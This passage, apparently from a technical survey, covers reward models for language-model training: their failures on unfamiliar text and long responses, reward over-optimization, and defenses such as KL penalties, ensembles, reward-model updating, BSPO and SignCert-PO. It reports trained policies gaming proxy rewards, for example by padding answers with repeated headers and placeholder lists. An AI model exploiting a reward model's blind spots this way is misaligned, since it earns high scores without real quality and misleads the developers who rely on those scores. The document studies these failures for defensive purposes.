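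Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On paraphrased and translated versions of familiar responses, the explicit models were usually more accurate, which fits the paper's theory that implicit models rely more on particular tokens. On mathematics and code, which were outside the training data, the implicit models did as well or better. Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar subjects are therefore separate problems, and a tester should report results for each. The results also suggest that an explicit model can sometimes recognize a familiar meaning in unfamiliar words, but they don't show that its scores were reliable.

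### Process reward models and reasoning

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can fail on the output of reasoning models, although they seem well suited to long reasoning. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* that, across seven language models, process rewards improved the results of ordinary mathematical models but did not improve those of reasoning models, and sometimes made them worse.

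To find out why, they broke down the internal states of one process reward model into separate features. Of the features they analyzed, 80% responded to formatting, such as spaces, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than to mathematics. Formatting could still determine less than 80% of the score, because a few mathematical features could have more influence than many formatting ones.

Responses from reasoning models also contain comments on the model's own thinking that standard solutions lack, and Dontsov and colleagues link these comments to the unreliable scores. A remark such as "Wait, that's wrong" can help a model recover from an error, but it may also be unfamiliar to the reward model, so the text can improve while its score becomes less reliable. A tester should include self-corrections in the samples and check whether the reward model prefers a corrected solution to an otherwise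 similar one that leaves the error in place.

### Scoring unfinished text

When a reward model scores longer and longer prefixes of a response, the point at which the score drops may not be where the fault is. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prefix scores can be arbitrary, because the Bradley–Terry loss on full responses doesn't constrain the scores of unfinished ones. For example, a reward model could give every unfinished prefix a score of zero and every complete response the right score, and its training loss would be as low as possible. A real network may still give sensible prefix scores, because it processes similar texts in similar ways.

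Their remedy is to train on prefixes as well. If annotators prefer y_w to y_l, the first i tokens of y_w should also score higher than the first i tokens of y_l:

loss at length i = −log σ(r(x, first i tokens of y_w) − r(x, first i tokens of y_l)).

With enough data, a prefix's score then reflects how likely the prefix is to lead to a preferred response. The score still doesn't show where the error is, because a good opening gets a low score if responses that begin that way usually end badly.

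A test of complete responses can still include unfinished text, because a length limit may cut some responses off before the reward model scores them. The tester should group these responses separately to avoid mistaking a problem with truncation for a problem with length.

### Results from benchmarks with long responses

Most benchmarks for reward models contain short responses. According to Chen and colleagues, the average response length in seven older ones ranges from 94 to 446 tokens. Newer benchmarks use longer text, but some lengthen the prompt or its supporting documents instead of the response.

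| Source | What gets longer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Skywork model with a scoring layer | Response, 1,000 to 8,000 tokens | Fairly stable |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Response, 1,000 to 8,000 tokens | Falls |
| Chen and colleagues, four language models as judges | Response, from the shortest to the longest quarter of each dataset | Generally falls on three of six datasets |

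On most items in Huang and colleagues' main test set, the reward model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The highest overall score was 74.9%, from a Skywork reward model with only 3 billion parameters. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 95.1% on the original RewardBench and 72.7% on this test set. Most of that drop probably comes from harder comparisons rather than longer responses, because INF-ORM also scored only 76.5% on RewardBench 2, a harder test with responses of about 312 tokens.

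The reasoning questions in that set are particularly informative because a program checked their answers, while language models labeled the other questions. Responses to the reasoning questions average about 6,000 tokens. Most reward models with a scoring layer chose the correct solution in about 70% of pairs, compared with 90.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can write out its reasoning before choosing.

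Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on preference pairs from four length ranges. For models with a scoring layer, the length of the training responses made little difference to accuracy on the long test set, but generative models did better after training on longer text. A reward model trained on short responses may therefore generalize to longer ones better than expected, but testers still need to check this for each model.

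Chen and colleagues tested language models as judges, rather than reward models with a scoring layer, against expert labels for responses averaging 9,250 tokens. The best combination of model and instructions, Qwen3-Max with a reference answer, reached 67.4% accuracy, and the average over 32 combinations was 56.4%. The strongest current models are newer than these judges and may do better. Longer responses were not always harder to judge. Accuracy generally fell with length for one set of research reports, for scientific surveys and for reasoning, but it peaked in the second-shortest quarter for another set of research reports and showed no consistent decline for creative writing or medical reviews.

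Length can hide a poor answer. In one example, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response contained about 12,000 tokens on software and general background, but only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Neither a fact check nor a support test would reveal this problem, since every sentence in such a response could be true and every token supported.

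Long prompts cause a different failure. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four generative reward models on responses to questions about long documents. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, the best model was almost always right on single-document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on a reasoning task. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model must have failed in some more basic way. Tang and colleagues report that long inputs often led to verdicts in the wrong format. A reward model with a scoring layer always returns a number, so its failures are harder to notice. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge the way language models manage long-term memory, also found lower accuracy on longer records.

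Reward models can fail on much shorter responses if they lack the necessary knowledge. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested them on answers of about 600 tokens to encyclopedic, scientific and medical questions. For each question, a language model wrote one answer with a relevant document and one without, and the answer written with the document counted as better. A Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters chose correctly 49% of the time, no better than guessing. RM-R1, a generative model with 7 billion parameters, reached 54%, or 68% after further training on similar pairs. The paper's OpenReward model, which is the same size as RM-R1, reached 91% after training on those pairs and with the ability to look up evidence. For factual responses, a tester should therefore check whether the reward model has access to the facts before blaming length or unsupported tokens.

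## Training against a reward model without leaving its support

A reward model that gives the wrong score to a few unusual responses does little harm if those responses rarely occur. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, even when the high score is a mistake. The proxy reward (the score that training optimizes) can then keep rising while the gold reward (the score of a stronger judge) falls. One of several defenses against this reward over-optimization is to use the support test as a training rule.

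### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

Suppose a reward model scores nearly all of a policy's responses correctly, and the quality of these responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one response in 1,000 is nonsense with a quality of −2, and the reward model gives it a score of 5. A developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

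| N | Chance that the sample contains nonsense | Average score of the kept response | Average quality of the kept response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.1 |

Quality rises and then collapses, although the reward model makes the same rare mistake throughout. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found over-optimization with both methods in 2023, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

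Small random errors would do less damage. If every score had an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance as quality, half of any gain in score would still be a real gain in quality. A falling gold reward therefore suggests that the reward model makes large errors on particular kinds of responses, and that training has shifted the language model toward those responses.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, each with its own rubric (a list of criteria). GPT-4o mini marked which criteria each response met, and the reward was the weighted share met. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 health questions. The researchers didn't use the stronger judge for training because it cost 20 times as much.

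The gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

GPT-4o mini may give higher scores than the gold judge, so a large gap between their curves would not by itself prove over-optimization. But scoring every response higher by the same amount would only shift the proxy curve up, and could not make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises. The gold judge's own errors might have changed as the responses changed, so Yang and colleagues also examined the text. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" without adding much content. On science questions, every late response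 reached the length limit.

To counter this, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. Leaving out half raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. This slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

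### KL penalties, ensembles and updated reward models

The main defenses differ in what they keep fixed or limit during training.

| Defense | What it limits | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Distance from the starting model | The reward model may be wrong close to the starting model, or right far from it |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among reward models | All of them may share a mistake |
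| Updating the reward model | Mismatch between the reward model and the current policy | The new labels may be wrong |
| Support-based training | Tokens outside β, the distribution of the reward model's training responses | The reward model may overrate supported responses |

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

r(x, y) − λ Σ log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π₀(y_t | x, y_<t)),

where π is the policy, π₀ its starting version and λ the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all tokens, so one very odd token costs little. Take λ = 0.01, and suppose training raises the probability of an odd token from 0.001 to nearly 1. The cost is 0.01 × 6.9, or about 0.07 points of reward. If training instead raises each of 500 ordinary tokens from 0.4 to 0.6, the cost is about 2 points. A penalty strong enough to charge a full point for the odd token would charge 29 points for the ordinary ones. The penalty is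 therefore poorly suited to stopping a policy that has found a single token the reward model overrates.

The penalty also measures distance from what the starting model writes, rather than from the text in the reward model's comparisons. If the starting model often writes Haskell and the comparisons contain none, the penalty doesn't discourage writing Haskell.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how a penalty can fall short. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. As the policy moved away from its starting version, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses dropped toward 50%. Even with the penalty set at λ = 0.01, the gold reward peaked and then declined.

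Ensembles rely on agreement between reward models instead of distance. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score from several reward models, while uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average score minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four reward models give one response 1.8, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2, and another 1, 2, 4 and 5. The second response has a higher average, 3 compared with 2, but its variance is 2.5. With a multiplier of 1, its reward drops to 0.5, while the first response's reward is 1.98. The penalty works here because the reward models disagree, but neither rule helps much when they share a mistake, as with the padded answer described earlier.

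A developer can also keep training the reward model as the policy changes. The most direct way is to collect new human comparisons of the policy's latest responses, but this is slow and expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, R2M, which needs no new labels. It feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model's scoring layer through a small added network. After each policy update, it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats them as preferred and rejected, and trains only the added network and the scoring layer on these pairs.

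With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for response length, from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. These comparisons came from a standard dataset rather than the trained policy, so they don't show whether the scores were reliable on the policy's most unusual responses.

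The labels are also a concern, because if a nonsense response gets the highest score, the update trains the reward model to prefer it even more strongly. When Huang and colleagues updated only the scoring layer, without the policy's hidden states, the chat win rate rose slightly to 31.0%, but the summary win rate fell from 75.3% to 66.9%. The full method raised the summary win rate to 81.6%, so the hidden states seem to add useful information beyond the scores.

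### How behavior-supported policy optimization works

Dai and colleagues propose behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which discourages unsupported tokens without changing the scores of supported responses. It does this through the value function, which reinforcement learning uses to evaluate individual tokens when the reward is given only at the end of the response.

The value Q(s, a) of a token a after a prefix s is the average final reward of the responses the policy would produce if it wrote a and then carried on as usual. The value of a token depends on the values of the tokens that may follow it, a relationship known as the Bellman equation. An algorithm can start with any guesses for Q and improve them by applying this equation repeatedly, a step that mathematicians call the Bellman operator. BSPO changes the operator to

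Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × (average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's next tokens a′), if β(a | s) > 0,

Q(s, a) ← Q_min, otherwise.

Here r(s, a) is the reward for adding token a to the prefix s, which is zero except at the end of the response, and s′ is the prefix with a added. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards a little less weight. Q_min is no higher than any value the policy could otherwise get. Each application of the operator multiplies the largest error in Q by at most γ, so repeated applications converge to the same Q from any starting values.

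Suppose a user asks for a two-word description of Canberra, and each word is one token. The policy begins with "planned" or "quiet". After "quiet" it always writes "city". After "planned" it writes "city" 80% of the time and "megalopolis" 20% of the time. The reward model overrates "megalopolis", which is unsupported and a bad description of a fairly small city.

| Response | Supported? | Reward model's score |
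|---|---|---|
| Planned city | Yes | 2 |
| Planned megalopolis | No | 6 |
| Quiet city | Yes | 1 |

In ordinary training, with γ set to 1 for simplicity, "megalopolis" has a value of 6 after "planned" and "city" has a value of 2, so the policy learns to write "planned megalopolis". BSPO replaces the 6 with a minimum value, which Dai and colleagues set to −15, and the policy learns to write "planned city" instead.

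The change also affects the first token. The value of "planned" is an average over what follows, so it is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−15) = −1.4. This is below the value of 1 for "quiet", even though "planned city" is the best response within the support. The problem goes away as the policy stops writing "megalopolis".

| Chance of "megalopolis" after "planned" | Ordinary value of "planned" | Value of "planned" in BSPO |
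|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 1.15 |
| 1% | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| 0% | 2 | 2 |

Once the chance drops below about 6%, "planned" is worth more than "quiet" again. At zero, "planned" has its ordinary value, because Q_min no longer enters the average. In general, if the policy writes only supported tokens, every supported token has its ordinary value, so the choice among them is the same as in ordinary training. KL penalties and ensembles don't have this property, since they can also lower the reward of familiar responses.

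Dai and colleagues prove that repeated updates improve the policy until it reaches the best of the supported policies. The proof assumes that the policy keeps visiting every prefix. In practice, a policy that abandoned "planned" early might rarely return to it, so training might not register that its value had recovered. More importantly, "best" in the theorem means scored highest by the reward model. If the reward model mistakenly gives "quiet city" a 3, BSPO will steer the policy toward that response.

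### Results against other methods

Dai and colleagues tested BSPO with the gold model and three small reward models described in the previous section. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without a KL penalty. They also compared it with two ensemble methods that use four reward models each, and with a version of PPO that tries to hold the proxy reward at a chosen limit. The proxy reward rose with every method. BSPO's gold reward rose steadily and was the highest with each reward model, while most of the other methods over-optimized.

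The version with a limit did poorly. It held the proxy reward near the limit while the gold reward kept changing, so a developer can't tell when to stop training just by watching the proxy reward.

The average number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply under the standard methods as over-optimization set in, but stayed low throughout under BSPO. This confirms that the training rule works as intended. The result is weaker evidence that unsupported tokens caused the over-optimization, because BSPO also kept responses from growing toward the maximum length.

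BSPO also moved further from the starting model than the KL-penalty runs did before its gold reward stopped rising, which supports the argument that distance is a poor substitute for support. The two methods can be combined, and the published BSPO procedure includes a KL penalty.

All these results depend on a gold model similar in kind to the reward models. A further test used a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o stood in for human judges and compared responses from several stages of training. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, where a 90-point lead means winning about 63% of the time. The starting model's rating was 1178.

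| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 1202 | 1195 |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 |

BSPO's final responses beat PPO's 63% of the time and the starting model's 62% of the time. Their advantage over the ensemble's responses was modest, at 57%. PPO declined slightly in this test, and its final responses won 47% of comparisons with the starting model.

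BSPO's responses also beat those of direct preference optimization about 74% of the time. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, so it never needs a reward model to score new text. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to BSPO's ability to explore new combinations of supported tokens.

### Choosing the threshold

Like the support test, BSPO needs a threshold above zero. Dai and colleagues tried five, from 0.001 down to 0.0000001. The three middle values, 0.0001 to 0.000001, all prevented over-optimization. The highest and lowest improved the gold reward more slowly, probably because 0.001 penalizes too many good tokens and 0.0000001 allows too many bad ones. When the lowest reward was −10, minimum values from −10 to −25 gave similar results.

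These experiments used responses of at most 512 tokens, and the threshold could matter more for longer ones. Suppose a policy's responses would normally score 2, but each token has a 0.0001 chance of falling below the threshold, and the whole response counts as −15 when this happens. The value of the first token is then about 1.2 for a 512-token response and −8.7 for a 10,000-token one. Making a short response 1,000 tokens longer lowers this value by about 1.6 points, so training would favor short responses even where longer ones are better. The effect shrinks as the policy learns to avoid low-probability tokens, but developers who use BSPO on long responses should check whether responses are getting shorter, and choose the threshold using responses of the length they need.

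### An independent comparison

Ono and colleagues tested BSPO against other methods on two tasks, using other models as judges. They also proposed a method of their own, SignCert-PO. For each response, they calculate how far the weights of the reward model's scoring layer would have to change to move its score to the other side of the average for its prompt, which would reverse its effect on training:

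Δ = |score − average score| / (distance between the response's hidden state and the average hidden state).

If two responses both score 0.5 above average, and their hidden states are at distances of 2 and 10 from the average, their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. The score of the more unusual response is therefore much easier to overturn. SignCert-PO multiplies each response's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.1, the familiar response has a weight of 0.6 and the unusual one has a weight of −1, so training makes the unusual response less probable despite its high score. The method doesn't need the reward model's training data or a second reward model.

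The table shows how often each method's responses beat human-written reference responses, according to the judge.

| Task and policy | Starting model | Standard training | Ensemble | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
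| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

BSPO clearly beat standard training on summaries with the two smaller models, but did clearly worse with the two larger ones. A plausible explanation is that the larger reward models were still fairly accurate on unsupported responses, so avoiding those responses hurt more than it helped. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, standard training already won 90% of the time, which left little over-optimization to prevent. On general instructions, BSPO did slightly better than standard training but still left the model worse than it started.

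Ono and colleagues ran BSPO only once in each of the last four settings, and they have an interest in their own method succeeding. They also used a different judge for the larger models, so model size may not explain the reversal. Still, the results make it unlikely that BSPO is always the better choice.

### What support-based training leaves out

Every judge in these experiments was a model rather than a person. The policies had at most 7 billion parameters and wrote short responses. Nobody has yet shown that BSPO helps a current large model write long reports.

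By design, the method also teaches the policy to avoid good responses that the reward model's data don't cover. The policy would learn to avoid the correct Haskell function from the earlier example as strongly as a string of random symbols. A developer can recover some of these good responses by collecting human comparisons for unsupported responses that score highly, then adding the comparisons to the reward model's training data. Responses that people like become supported, and retraining corrects the high scores of those they dislike.

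Errors inside the support are harder to deal with. Common formatting passes the support test even when a policy overuses it, so BSPO would probably not prevent the headers and placeholder lists in the rubric experiments. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts, whatever its reward score.

### Does staying close make training safer?

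In the experiment described earlier, Sahoo and colleagues gave three versions of a Qwen3 model increasingly strong penalties for leaving the starting version, then trained each against an ensemble. During that later training, they also measured accuracy on school mathematics problems. They measured damage by adding up the amounts by which the proxy reward, relative to its initial level, exceeded accuracy on the same scale. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, from the weakest penalty to the strongest. The most cautious version therefore had the most damage, which seems to count against caution in general.

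The evidence for a general rule is weak. There were only three versions, and those with a stronger penalty in the earlier training also had a stronger one in the later training, so either could have caused the difference. For most of each run, the proxy reward was below accuracy on this scale, and the total ignores those periods. In the version with the weakest penalty, the gap reached −3 million, which suggests the scale was unstable.

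The proposed explanation also fits the measurements poorly. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a strong penalty makes the policy's responses less varied, which drives later training toward the reward model's weak points. But the three versions were almost equally unpredictable before the later training, and the most cautious one became slightly less predictable during it. The study justifies testing whether early caution helps, but it doesn't justify abandoning it. It also doesn't test BSPO, which limits tokens by their probability under β rather than by their distance from a starting model.

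Evidence from a different kind of training suggests that confining a policy to familiar text may limit it less than it seems to. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, studied models trained with verifiable rewards, where a program or an answer key checks the final answer. They counted a question as within a model's "support" if at least one of many sampled answers (often thousands) was correct. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones its base model had never solved. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model had not, but failed to solve 175 that its base model had.

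The training still raised single-attempt accuracy on a hard graph-coloring task from 12% to 96%, although the model solved every problem within 2,048 attempts both before and after training. Much of the benefit came from making good answers more frequent rather than from discovering new ones, and a policy restricted to supported tokens could benefit in the same way.

The limit has exceptions. New successes made up 10% of the questions solved by one small model, OLMo-2 1B. On most benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved more new questions after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions than after reinforcement learning, so it was able to learn a wider range. The limit is also hard to locate by sampling. If a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts on average, a test with 8,192 attempts will find no correct answer 44% of the time.

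"Support" in this research means what the base model can already solve, whereas β describes the responses a reward model was trained to score. A policy can stay within its base model's abilities and still write text that the reward model can't score properly. The Haskell function is an example, since the base model could write it before any reinforcement learning. A program that runs the function on test cases can reward it correctly without any training on Haskell, so a developer with such a check doesn't need β to decide whether to trust the reward.
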